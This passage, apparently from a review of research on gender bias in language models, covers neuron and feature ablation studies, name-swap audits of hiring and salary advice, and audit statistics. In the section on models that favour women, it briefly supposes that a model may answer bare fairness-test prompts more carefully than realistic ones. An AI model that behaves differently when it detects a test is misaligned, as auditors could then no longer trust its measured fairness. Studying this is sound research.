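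Names were a much stronger cue than stereotypes. Llama-3.1-8B gave "she" an average probability of 78.5% after female names and "he" 76.8% after male names. After stereotypically male words it gave "he" 55.1%, but after stereotypically female words it gave "she" only 14.6%. This modestly supports a male default, at least when the subject isn't a name.

### Finding the circuits

Llama has more than a million connections between its components, so patching them one by one would take a long time. Veloso and Schütze instead used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which estimates the effect of patching each connection. The method compares every prompt with a counterpart of the other gender, for instance with John in place of Mary. The score of the connection from component u to component v is

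score = (change in u's output between the two prompts) × (average sensitivity of the result to v's input)

The sensitivity is how much the model's result on the task would change if v's input changed slightly. It can be misleading at a single point, because small changes hardly affect the result when the model already gives one answer a probability close to 1. The method averages it over five points on the way from one prompt to the other. If u's output changes by 2 and the five sensitivities are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, their average is 0.3 and the score is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. In a real model both factors are vectors, and the multiplication is a dot product. A connection gets a high score only if u responds differently to Mary and John and the difference affects the answer.

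The models seldom assign a high probability to any particular name or noun, so Veloso and Schütze compared circuits only for the eight combinations that end in a pronoun or a gender. For each, they kept the highest-scoring connections, adding 10,000 at a time, until the circuit alone recovered at least 80% of the full model's performance, a measure they call faithfulness. Even a circuit of 100,000 connections contains less than 7% of the model's connections.

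They then ran each circuit on the other tasks. The table shows faithfulness for names and stereotypical words. Values above 1 mean the circuit did better than the full model.

| Model and answer | Name circuit on names | Stereotype circuit on names | Name circuit on stereotypes | Stereotype circuit on stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, pronoun | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Llama, gender | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
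| OLMo, pronoun | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| OLMo, gender | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The connections that link "nurse" to "she" are also sufficient to link "Mary" to "she". The connections for "Mary" work less well for "nurse", especially when Llama has to output a gender. The stereotype circuit may therefore contain most of the name circuit, plus connections used only for stereotypes.

The overlap figures are compatible with this. Veloso and Schütze measure overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that belong to either. The overlap between the name and stereotype circuits was 0.40 for pronouns and 0.08 for gender in Llama, and 0.32 and 0.25 in OLMo. The value of 0.08 could reflect near-independence or a difference in size. If a name circuit had 10,000 connections and all of them belonged to a stereotype circuit with 125,000, the overlap would be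 0.08. The overlap in components was much higher, between 0.48 and 0.71.

Veloso and Schütze report that circuits for name prompts transferred least to other tasks. In their published faithfulness scores, Llama's two name circuits recovered an average of about 60% of performance on the other seven tasks, compared with 74% for circuits for factual words and 77% for circuits for stereotypical words. One other circuit, for predicting a pronoun from "woman" or "man", recovered only 54%. The difference was much smaller in OLMo, where name circuits averaged 86% and circuits for both other kinds of word averaged 88%. Llama may therefore be unusual in processing names relatively separately.

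The method may also partly explain this pattern. For both "sister" and "nurse", the counterpart was generally an explicit word for the other gender, such as "male", while for "Mary" it was another name. The circuits for "sister" and "nurse" therefore depend on a similar contrast, which could exaggerate how much they have in common and make names look more separate than they are.

### Zeroing the stereotype neurons

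Veloso and Schütze next looked for individual neurons that lead a model to state a gender for a stereotypical subject, because someone trying to remove bias would probably target these. They scored each neuron by raising its activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps and adding up the effect on the expected answer. They then set the activations of the 10 or 50 highest-scoring neurons to zero.

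| Model | Neurons set to zero | Probability of stereotyped answer (%) | Probability of correct factual answer (%) | Factual prompts answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0 | 67.7 | 91.5 | 100.0 |
| Llama | 10 | 63.6 | 90.1 | 98.9 |
| Llama | 50 | 47.0 | 79.9 | 89.6 |
| OLMo | 0 | 63.7 | 90.1 | 98.9 |
| OLMo | 10 | 56.3 | 85.5 | 97.3 |
| OLMo | 50 | 56.3 | 82.8 | 93.4 |

The probabilities measure how likely the model is to give the expected answer rather than the opposite gender or a third, neutral answer. Zeroing 50 random neurons in Llama changed them by at most 0.02 percentage points, so the damage comes from the specific neurons targeted.

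In OLMo, zeroing 50 neurons lowered the probability of stereotyped and factual answers almost equally, by 7.4 and 7.3 percentage points. In Llama, stereotyped answers fell by 20.6 points and factual ones by 11.6, so the ablation was partly selective in Llama and hardly selective in OLMo. The probability lost by Llama's stereotyped answers went to the neutral answers "they" and "person", which rose from 3.4% to 29.2%. This is arguably an improvement for a nurse of unknown gender, but on factual prompts the wrong gender also became more likely, rising from 7.2% to 12.4%.

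Results on more natural sentences point more clearly to entanglement. Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar (2023), in *DiFair*, had already found that methods for reducing bias usually also reduce useful gender knowledge. Only some sentences in their test set contain a gender cue. A good model should prefer words of one gender after a cue and have no preference without one. Zeroing 50 neurons in Llama cut the gap between male and female words to about a third of its original size in both kinds of sentence, from 45.6 to 15.3 points with a cue and from 6.5 to 2.2 without one. In OLMo, both gaps fell to roughly half. The ablation weakened gender in general, but it would have looked like a success on a test that used only the neutral sentences.

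In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) cut bias scores by 22% to 85% by zeroing neurons in three models, across four languages and seven kinds of bias, including gender. Their bias test has a similar limitation. Each question describes two people without giving enough information to choose between them, so the correct answer is "unknown". A model that always chose this answer would score perfectly, even if it could no longer identify a sister as female.

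Veloso and Schütze also zeroed neurons in Llama that ranked highly for stereotypical subjects but not for factual ones. Zeroing 50 of these raised the probability of the stereotyped answer by 0.3 points. This suggests that the two kinds of subject share the neurons that produce most of the effect, though excluding the shared neurons may simply have left the weaker ones.

The size of the damage also depends on the replacement value. When 50 neurons were set to averages instead of zeros, Llama's score on factual answers fell by only 3.3 points, but OLMo's fell by 32.5. So the ablation method can reverse which model seems more entangled. Some of the damage isn't specific to gender. After Veloso and Schütze zeroed five neurons in OLMo, its ten most likely next words for prompts about stereotypical subjects included far fewer personal pronouns, often with verbs in their place.

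Some overlap between name recognition and stereotyping is probably unavoidable, because both must eventually raise the score of "she" for a model to produce it. One neuron in OLMo's last layer lowers the scores of "she", "her" and "woman", and it ranks highly for predicting pronouns from names, factual words and stereotypical words. Gamboa and colleagues also found their bias neurons mostly in the deepest layers. Switching off such a neuron affects the pronoun regardless of why the model was about to produce it. The models could still use separate routes in earlier layers to recognise names and apply stereotypes.

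The neuron results suggest that the models may process names at least partly separately from stereotypical words. When the task was to state a gender, 57 of Llama's 100 highest-ranked neurons for stereotypical words were also in the top 100 for factual words, but only 22 were in the top 100 for names. In OLMo, the figures were 76 and 48. The factual scores in the tables combine prompts about names such as Mary with prompts about words such as "sister", so they don't show how much switching components off impaired name recognition.

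### Removing features for names

Shan and Mueller asked Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model further trained to follow instructions, to label lists of eight words as male or female. The words were either first names or professions. The study used 41 professions and 400 names, 50 for each gender in each of four racial or ethnic groups.

They ablated sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons, setting to zero the 100 features in each layer that they estimated had the most influence on the label. After they removed the features for labeling names, the average skew of the profession labels fell by 6.1%, while accuracy on names rose from 87.3% to 88.0%. They concluded that stereotyping and name recognition rely on independent mechanisms.

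These changes are tiny in terms of actual answers. Each name appeared four times, so the rise in accuracy amounts to about 11 more correct labels out of 1,600. Each profession appeared eight times, which gives 328 labels. Shan and Mueller measure skew with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from an even split:

skew = P(male) × log₂(P(male) / 0.5) + P(female) × log₂(P(female) / 0.5)

| Labels for one profession | Skew |
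|---|---|
| 8 male, 0 female | 1.00 |
| 7 male, 1 female | 0.46 |
| 6 male, 2 female | 0.19 |
| 4 male, 4 female | 0.00 |

Nearly all professions had exactly the same skew before and after the ablation. Shan and Mueller name three exceptions. Skew fell by 0.54 each for CEO and supervisor, and by 0.59 for cook. Skew falls by 0.54 when one of eight identical labels switches to the other gender, and by 0.59 when one of seven does. Together, the three changes lower the average skew across 41 professions by 0.041, which is almost all of the reported reduction of 0.042 (from 0.686 to 0.644). The 6.1% reduction therefore seems to come from about three changed labels out of 328.

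The experiment can't show whether stereotyping depends on name recognition, because name recognition was still intact. The model labeled names slightly better without the features that were supposed to matter most for that task. Either the selection missed the important features or other features compensated for their loss. The opposite test has the same weakness. Removing the features for labeling professions left name accuracy unchanged but reduced the skew by only 3.5%, so stereotyping was also largely intact.

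Shan and Mueller describe features that respond to dates, numbers, technical terms and computer code, and suggest that the model associates formal language with competence, and competence with particular groups. But the prompts differ only in the eight words in each list, so the formality of the request can't explain why the model labels one profession differently from another. Such features may instead help the model keep to the required format of dashes and line breaks. Removing the profession features made the output 70.5% harder for another model to predict, which Shan and Mueller attribute mainly to messier formatting.

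The result also depended on whether the model had to write the label or the word first. When the label came first, removing features reduced the skew but also made the model worse at labeling names, a trade-off Veloso and Schütze would expect.

A test on Winogender provides better evidence for selective removal. The set has 720 sentences in which a system must work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the pronoun conflicts with the majority gender of the occupation. Removing the profession features raised accuracy on these from 69.6% to 79.6%. Accuracy on the other 480 fell only slightly, from about 83% to 82% (calculated from the published totals). The model seems to have relied less on stereotypes without losing its general ability to interpret pronouns.

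However, removing another set of features raised accuracy on the 240 sentences almost as much, to 78.3%, even though it slightly increased the skew of the profession labels. The improvement may therefore have little to do with the stereotypes that the labeling task measures. Removing random features would be a useful control. The sentences also don't test whether the model still recognises names.

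### How far the two studies conflict

The conclusions are opposed, but the experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Veloso and Schütze | Shan and Mueller |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-7B | Gemma-2-9B-IT |
| Names | 20 | 400 |
| Units removed | 10 or 50 neurons in total | 100 features per layer |
| Main selection | Neurons for stating gender from stereotypical words | Features for labeling names |
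| Task | Complete a sentence | Label a list of words |
| Measure | Probabilities and preferred answers | Accuracy and skew of labels |

The difference in measures alone could explain part of the disagreement. Labels change only when the model's preferred answer changes, so they can miss a substantial loss of confidence. When Veloso and Schütze zeroed ten neurons in Llama, the share of prompts on which it preferred the stereotyped answer fell from 78.8% to 77.5%, and the share on which it preferred the correct factual answer fell from 100% to 98.9%. By this measure, their ablation would also look almost harmless. The entanglement became obvious with a stronger intervention, but Shan and Mueller's main test did not affect stereotyping strongly enough to allow a comparison.

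The choice of units could explain more of it. Take name A from the background section, with the activation (2, 1), and suppose that the direction (0.6, 0.8) encodes the name's gender and (0.8, −0.6) encodes a stereotype. The projections onto these directions are 2.0 and 1.0. Setting the first entry to zero leaves (0, 1), which changes both projections, to 0.8 and −0.6. Removing only the stereotype direction leaves (1.2, 1.6), which keeps the gender projection at 2.0 and reduces the stereotype projection to zero. Two kinds of information can therefore be entangled in individual neurons and still be separable as directions. Autoencoder features are directions, so removing them could in principle work in cases where zeroing neurons does not.

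Shan and Mueller haven't shown that this happens for names and gender stereotypes. They repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B and reduced the skew by about 24% without harming name accuracy. The skew started at only 0.115, so the absolute reduction was smaller than in the larger model. They couldn't repeat the experiment on Llama because the available autoencoders gave attribution scores too low to use.

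The measured results therefore conflict much less than the conclusions do. Veloso and Schütze have good evidence that factual and stereotypical gender share components, though the evidence is weaker for names than for words like "sister". Shan and Mueller's results leave open whether the two can be separated, but their main experiment changed too little to show that they are independent. A direct test would remove features and neurons from the same model at increasing strengths and track the probabilities for names and professions separately. If stereotyping fell sharply well before name recognition did, the two would be at least partly separable.

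## Swapping names and comparing outputs

In a name-swap audit, researchers give a model two inputs that differ only in the name and compare the answers. They don't need access to the model's activations, so they can also test commercial models whose internals are secret. Recent audits have found fairly consistently that models usually suggest higher salaries for men. Findings about who should get the job are much less consistent. Some researchers find that models prefer men, others that models prefer women, and a large study from November 2026 found almost no difference on average.

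### An average close to zero

That study, *Automating inequality?*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and grew out of a project at Bocconi University in Italy. Elass (2024) had registered the plan more than two years earlier in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*. Models would write and screen résumés after a prompt that described the job seeker as a woman, as a man, or without a gender.

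Antipov (2026) reports in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* that researchers had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations in the US, an average of 60 per model and occupation. The models were Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1, GPT 5.4, Mistral Large 3, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek 3.2. They then rated the applicants and suggested salaries.

Female applicants scored about 2.7% lower than male applicants in occupations where women hold at most 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where women hold more than 80%. Across all occupations, the difference nearly disappeared.

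In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert reactions to the study, Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School thinks this cancellation explains why earlier studies contradicted each other. It probably explains some of the contradictions, because an overall average depends on the mix of jobs. With 20 occupations at −2.7% and 20 at +2.7%, the average is zero. If a researcher happened to leave out half of the second group, the average would be −0.9%, and the same model would appear biased against women.

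A 2.7% gap in scores can have a large effect when employers use a cutoff, as they often do. In the study's simulation of hiring, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screening. As a hypothetical example, suppose men's scores average 80 with a standard deviation of 10, women's average 2.7% less (77.8), both follow a bell curve, and only applicants above 90 pass. Then 15.9% of the men and 11.2% of the women pass, a gap of 4.7 points that makes a woman about 30% less likely to pass than a man. The same gap would matter much less if half of all applicants passed.

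When the models wrote résumés for women, they more often emphasized friendliness and willingness to help colleagues. The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, and trained a classifier to guess the intended gender from the remaining text. It was right 81% of the time. The classifier resembles a probe, but it works on finished text instead of activations. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) points out that the figure doesn't measure how well an employer could identify the gender of real applicants. But it does mean that deleting the name from a résumé written by a model may not make it anonymous.

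At the second stage, the researchers changed only the stated gender on a finished résumé, and the models rated it differently. A woman could therefore be disadvantaged by both the wording and the rating. Giving the models detailed information about education and experience reduced the differences in wording but not the bias in rating.

Most of these results come from prompts that stated the applicant's gender rather than using names. In those prompts, the models suggested on average 1.6% less pay for women, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. The difference could reach about $186 in occupations with a large pay gap between men and women. When the researchers used names instead, five of the six models still suggested less for women in those occupations, but GPT 5.4 suggested more. Tonneau and colleagues had found similar inconsistencies between cues in medical, salary and legal advice.

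### When a gap is larger than chance

Models usually choose their words partly at random, and some résumés are better than others, so two groups of applicants will rarely get exactly equal results. Suppose a researcher sends a model 1,000 résumés with male-coded names and 1,000 different résumés with female-coded names, and the model invites 52% of the men and 48% of the women. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance:

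SE = √(0.52 × 0.48 / 1,000 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 1,000) ≈ 0.022

The gap of 0.04 is about 1.8 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. If the names had no effect on the model's outputs, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time.

The researcher can often get a clearer answer by using the same 1,000 résumés twice, once with each kind of name. Differences in quality between résumés then cancel out. If the model makes the same decision for both versions of a résumé, that pair contributes nothing to the gap, so the test depends on the other pairs:

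z = (number invited only with the male name − number invited only with the female name) / √(number of pairs with different decisions)

In each row of the following table, the model invites 52% of the men and 48% of the women.

| Both versions invited | Only male version | Only female version | Neither | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 70 | 30 | 450 | 4.0 |
| 350 | 170 | 130 | 350 | 2.3 |
| 250 | 270 | 230 | 250 | 1.8 |

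The first row would be very strong evidence that the name matters. The last row is roughly what would happen if the model's decisions on the two versions were unrelated, in which case pairing doesn't help. How much pairing helps depends on how consistently the model judges a résumé.

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, applied this principle to 2,484 public résumés. They made twelve versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and compared only versions of the same résumé. They treated each résumé, rather than each answer, as the unit of analysis because twelve answers about the same work history are not independent evidence.

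A separate problem is that random variation in the model's answers can be mistaken for bias. Keita and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to recommend ten jobs for each version and compared the top five for the male and female versions. They measured the overlap as the number of shared titles divided by the number of distinct titles in the two lists combined. The average was 0.372. Two lists of five that share two titles have an overlap of 2/8, or 0.25, and lists that share three have an overlap of 3/7, or 0.43, so the model typically changed two or three of the five recommendations. Some of those changes may have nothing to do with gender, because the model may also change its recommendations when it gets the same prompt twice. Keita and colleagues therefore repeated identical prompts for eight résumés to get a baseline.

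When a model has to choose between two candidates, their order matters as well. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) found that most models tended to choose whichever candidate came first in the prompt. If the men were always listed first, this tendency would look like a preference for men.

The number of names also limits an audit's precision. Suppose a researcher uses ten names for each gender, and individual names shift the suggested salary by about $2,000 for reasons unrelated to gender, perhaps because some sound older or wealthier. The difference between the two groups then has a standard error of about $900, even after a million queries, and only using more names can reduce it. Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 different full names per group, and no name appeared on more than 12 résumés.

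Large audits also involve many comparisons. Keita and colleagues ran 555 tests for each of two hiring roles they assigned to the models. If gender and race had no effect, about 28 of every 555 tests would still appear significant by chance at a 5% threshold. They used a standard correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries.

A result of "no significant difference" needs just as much care. In their small experiment with eight résumés, Keita and colleagues estimated that names and pronouns raised GPT-4o-mini's salary for men by $63, with a 95% confidence interval from −$563 to +$729. The interval includes zero, but its upper end is close to the gaps of $756 and $899 that they found for this model in their main experiment. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) adds that researchers rarely confirm that their test can detect bias at all. They could check by also making a change that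 ought to matter, such as deleting a degree from some of the résumés. If the model's scores didn't change, equal scores for Luis and Alejandra would not be reassuring.

### Is it the name or the wording?

Keita and colleagues tested five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral. Each model assessed every résumé twice, once in the role of a regular recruiter and once in the role of a senior HR expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got salary estimates 0.98% to 2.82% higher than the female versions. The result held under 48 ways of analyzing the data.

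However, the versions differed in more than the name. In one example, the female version described Mrs. Emily Walker (she/her) as "understanding" and a "people manager", while the male version described Mr. Ryan Allen as "technical" and a "technical lead". Both had the same qualifications and experience, but a recruiter might reasonably expect a technical lead to earn more.

To separate the two influences, Keita and colleagues took 300 résumés and also made crossed versions, pairing Mr. Allen's name line with the female-coded wording and Mrs. Walker's with the male-coded wording. The table shows the percentage rise in salary when they changed either the name line (name, title and pronouns) or the wording from female to male. GPT-3.5 was no longer available for this test.

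| Model | Name line, recruiter | Wording, recruiter | Name line, HR expert | Wording, HR expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41* | 1.03 | −0.19* | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek | 1.47 | 1.03 | 0.45* | 1.51 |
| Llama | 1.33 | 2.34 | 1.99 | 1.68 |
| Mistral | 1.19 | 2.48 | 0.47* | 2.85 |

\* Not statistically significant

The wording raised the salary in all eight cases, and the name line raised it in four. For GPT-4o-mini, the wording seems to account for the whole gap, and the name line, if anything, slightly favored women. Where the name line had a significant effect, it accounted for 32% to 59% of the total, though these shares are imprecise because there were only 300 résumés.

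The name line can also reveal marital status, because "Mrs." indicates that a woman is married. In GPT-3.5, using "Mrs." instead of "Ms." changed the salary gap by $570 in the recruiter's role. The other models showed no significant difference between the two titles.

The résumé's wording mattered even more when the models wrote short recommendations. They used fewer adjectives of warmth for the male versions, by about five percentage points in Mistral's case. This difference came mostly from the wording, some of which the models repeated. Almost none of it came from the name line, which had a significant effect in only one of 16 tests of warmth and assertiveness, and that effect went against the stereotype. Someone who looked only at the recommendations for Mrs. Walker and Mr. Allen could easily have attributed the difference to their names.

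This experiment and the PNAS study together suggest how gender could influence a decision even after an employer removes every name. When models write résumés, they tend to describe women as helpful and friendly, and models that read résumés suggest lower salaries for people described that way. The two groups of researchers used different models and different wording, so nobody has yet measured the whole effect, from résumé writing to salary suggestion, with Keita and colleagues' descriptors. But the PNAS researchers found that the wording their own models had chosen affected the ratings.

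Keita and colleagues also varied which information the models were told to use. They asked for a salary based on the entire profile and, separately, for one "based on the name only", although the model saw the full résumé both times. The name-only request widened the gap in eight of ten cases. In the recruiter's role, Mistral's gap rose from $2,088 to $4,846. Because this request directs the model to the name, the larger figures show how far names can move an estimate but are a poor guide to ordinary use.

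### Models that prefer women

Several experiments have found the opposite bias in hiring. Keita and colleagues summarize one by Karvonen and Marks (2025), in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt contained realistic details about the company. Interview rates then favored women and Black candidates by up to 12 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias by editing the models' activations.

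The twelve-point gap is the largest, and typical gaps are smaller. Still, the experiment gives serious reason to doubt audits that use bare prompts. A short prompt with a résumé and two possible names looks like a test of fairness, and a model may have learned to respond carefully to such tests. Employers would normally tell a model about the company and the job, so an audit that leaves out this information may miss a bias that appears in practice.

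Karvonen and Marks are not the only researchers to find a model favoring women. Keita and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment led by Jiafu An (a different An from the researcher behind the Luis and Alejandra example), in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés. The model gave higher scores to women but lower scores to Black men, so it did not favor every group that employers have discriminated against. By contrast, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three models that rank résumés by comparing vectors and found that they favored female-associated names in only 11.1% of cases.

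The mix of occupations is one possible reason for such disagreements. Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) tested automated CV screening with synthetic data and concluded that researchers need to assess fairness separately in each context.

Another plausible cause is the training that developers add after a model has learned to predict text. If they reward answers that avoid discrimination against women, a model may learn to favor women when a decision looks like potential discrimination. This would fit the PNAS researchers' finding that models are easy to overcorrect. Asking the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing, but according to Carrasco Farré, asking them to favor women raised women's scores by more than 20%, regardless of occupation. None of these experiments compared a model before and after the later training, so this explanation remains a guess.

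### Advice about pay

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tested what models recommend to someone preparing to negotiate a job offer. In the first experiment, the user stated a gender, an age of 35 or 45, and one of three occupations, such as marketing manager. Over 6,000 queries, the models suggested on average $2,408 more for men, and the figure was higher for men in every combination of age and occupation.

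The second experiment replaced the stated gender with first names and matching pronouns. Born and colleagues sent 20,000 queries to each of four models and kept qualifications, experience and occupation the same. Suggested salaries were higher for men in all four models. The gap averaged $5,820, and was $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

That average is misleading, as Born and colleagues warn. If each model counts equally, the three models other than Claude average only about $2,500, so Claude accounts for most of the total. The agreement in direction is more informative, although with 20,000 queries per model even a tiny difference would be statistically significant. Born and colleagues also used only stereotypically White names, and they acknowledge that the names may have signaled age or class as well as gender.

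The models also advised women and men to negotiate for different things. In the first experiment, where the models could write freely, 80% of mentions of childcare support were in advice to women and 89% of mentions of client engagement were in advice to men. Health and retirement benefits came up about equally often for both. In the second experiment, each model ranked the same 25 items by importance. Born and colleagues report the differences as odds ratios, where a value above 1 means the models gave the item more priority for women.

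| Item | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options or equity | 0.61 |

An odds ratio of 2.32 means that an item with a 50% chance of a high ranking in advice to a man would have about a 70% chance in advice to a woman. Of the 25 items, 10 ranked significantly higher for women and 14 for men. Only wellness programs showed no significant difference.

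Born and colleagues then asked 500 US adults how strongly they associated each item with a breadwinner or a caregiver. The more strongly participants associated an item with caregiving, the more priority the models tended to give it when advising women (rank correlation 0.71). The users had not mentioned children, family or their own preferences.

Born and colleagues argue that applying a group's average to someone who has revealed no preferences is statistical discrimination, even if the average is accurate. They are answering a possible defence of the models, which is that they predict what people want. If women on average care more about flexible hours, advice that puts flexible hours first will suit more women. Born and colleagues add that preferences depend partly on circumstances, such as who is expected to look after children, and that such advice may help keep those circumstances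 in place.

The defense is somewhat persuasive for parental leave, where people want different things, though the model could ask users what they want. It is weak for salary targets, because there is no reason to think that a woman wants less money than a man with the same job and experience. Even if a model correctly predicts that she will be offered less, the user wanted to know what to ask for, and a lower target could help make the prediction come true.

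The same distinction complicates Keita and colleagues' results. A request to estimate a salary could mean what the applicant is likely to earn or what the employer should pay. If the model's estimate is a forecast, a slightly lower figure for women reflects a real pay gap, and whether it is unfair depends on how it is used. An economist might use the forecast to study the pay gap, but an employer who used it to set salaries would be discriminating.

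### Why direction and size vary

Whether a model favors men or women seems to depend mostly on the task. In the PNAS study, the same six models showed almost no average gap when they scored applicants but suggested less pay for women. Keita and colleagues and Born and colleagues also found that pay suggestions favored men, using different models and quite different prompts. Models may have learned this pattern from the many published statistics and articles about pay differences between men and women. Developers may also have focused more on hiring decisions than on salary figures. None of these experiments directly tested either explanation.

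Models also differ on the same task, even when they come from one company. Born and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini suggested higher salaries for male-coded names, whereas GPT-5.4 was the exception in the PNAS study and favored female-coded names in occupations with a large pay gap. The prompts and occupations also differed, so model size may not be the reason. Still, a result from one version of a model may not apply to another.

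The wording of the prompt can matter almost as much. Keita and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with hiring emails in which acceptance rates shifted across 820 versions of the prompt. When they changed the role in their own prompt from recruiter to HR expert, Mistral's average salary fell by 9.4% and Llama's rose by 7.2%, several times the gap between men and women. Changing the role did not reliably reduce that gap. Llama's gap was larger in the role of an experienced expert with fairness training ($2,715) than in that of a recruiter under pressure ($2,082), although the comparison is less certain because part of the data came from later runs.

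An employer can't conclude much from a general claim that "language models favor women" or "favor men". Carrasco Farré argues that audits should examine each occupation separately, since a system could pass on average and still treat women unfairly in engineering and men unfairly in nursing. This is sensible but requires many résumés. The PNAS researchers generated over 35,000 and still had only about 60 per model and occupation, or at most 30 for each gender. In the earlier example, 1,000 résumés per group were not enough to confirm a gap of four percentage points. An employer testing a single occupation would need many more than that, or a model consistent enough for pairing to help.

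### Internal causes and real applicants

A well-designed audit establishes that changing the name changes the output, but not how. Born and colleagues list several possible sources of the differences they found, including the training text, later training on human feedback, hidden instructions to the model and how the model samples its answers. Their experiments can't distinguish between these.

An audit also can't show that a model used the gender direction or the other representations researchers have found in activations. If salaries fall when Alejandra replaces Luis, the cause could be an association with age or class rather than gender. Repeating the audit with the gender direction removed from the name's activations would help separate these explanations.

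An audit that finds no gap also can't tell us whether the model uses gender in other tasks. The gender of a sign-off name hardly affected the documents in Van Koevering and Field's experiment, but the same model might use the name's gender when someone asks it to suggest a salary.

The consequences for real applicants are even less certain. Keita and colleagues' prompts mentioned no vacancy, budget or competing applicants, and nobody was hired or rejected. Recruiters might ignore a model's salary estimate, correct it or trust it too much. The PNAS researchers simulated a hiring cutoff, which is closer to an actual decision, but they did not follow real applications either. Carrasco Farré worries that a small difference could add up if companies apply the same model to thousands or millions of candidates. The total effect would depend on how many companies use such models and how closely they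 follow the scores.

A lower salary target in negotiation advice could plausibly lead to lower pay. Born and colleagues cite decades of research showing that people's expectations before a negotiation affect the outcome, but they did not test whether women who receive such advice ask for less. Individual users are unlikely to notice the problem, because a woman who gets a target of $150,000 can't see what the model would have told a man with the same qualifications.

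## Whether internal measures predict biased outputs

A name-swap audit can take thousands of prompts and still cover only one task. If models with a stronger internal gender signal also produced more biased outputs, researchers could measure the signal once and predict how a model would treat Luis and Alejandra in unaudited tasks. Researchers have looked for this link since the days of static word vectors, and the correlations they report range from about zero to about 0.9. Much of that range comes from differences in what they compared.

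### Comparing two rankings

Many of these studies use a rank correlation, which compares the order of two sets of scores and ignores their size. Suppose a researcher has two scores for each of five occupations. The internal score is the projection of the job title onto the gender direction, with the female end positive. The output score is how many percentage points more often a model predicts that occupation for female-coded names than for male-coded ones. The numbers in this table are invented.

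| Occupation | Internal score | Rank | Output score | Rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 2.1 | 1 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Dietitian | 1.6 | 2 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| Journalist | 0.2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Pastor | −0.9 | 4 | −10 | 5 | 1 |
| Plumber | −1.8 | 5 | −8 | 4 | 1 |

For n items without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

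The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. Five occupations are too few for a firm conclusion, because a random order has an 8 in 120 chance of giving a correlation of 0.8 or more.

If every output score were a tenth as large, the ranks would stay the same and ρ would still be 0.8. A high correlation across occupations can therefore show where a model is most biased, but not how biased it is. To test whether internal scores can be used to identify the less biased of two models, a researcher has to compare many models, with one data point per model.

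### From word vectors to applications

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether the Word Embedding Association Test predicts bias in systems that use word vectors. They trained vectors with word2vec and with fastText, which also uses pieces of words. They then used the vectors to build two kinds of system, one that worked out whom a pronoun refers to and one that detected hate speech on Twitter.

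To get a range of bias levels, the researchers made some vectors more biased and others less biased. They either removed stereotyped or counter-stereotyped sentences from the training text, or took finished vectors and moved pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart. After each change, they repeated the association test, retrained the system and measured its bias again.

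The pronoun test used WinoBias, a set of paired sentences. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", the pronoun fits the stereotype of a male physician. The other version replaces "he" with "she". A system that does better on the first version than on the second is biased. The hate speech test compared accuracy on tweets about men with accuracy on tweets about women.

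Across hundreds of trained models, the researchers found no general correlation between association scores and bias in applications. With word2vec, higher association scores went with more bias in the pronoun task, but with fastText they did not. In English hate speech detection, one measure of bias rose with the association score when the researchers had altered finished vectors, but fell as the score rose when they had altered the training text. They concluded that nobody should use the association test to measure progress in removing bias from applications.

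The result is only indirectly relevant to names. The original test of careers and family uses names such as John and Amy, but Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced them with general gender words because their pronoun sentences don't contain names.

A more serious problem is that the two measures often concerned different stereotypes. One of the association tests compares mathematics with the arts, while WinoBias concerns occupations. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) repeated the analysis with matching words. They took the stereotypically male and female jobs from WinoBias and measured how close each was to "he" and "him" or to "she" and "her". They generated 45 sets of vectors with different amounts of bias.

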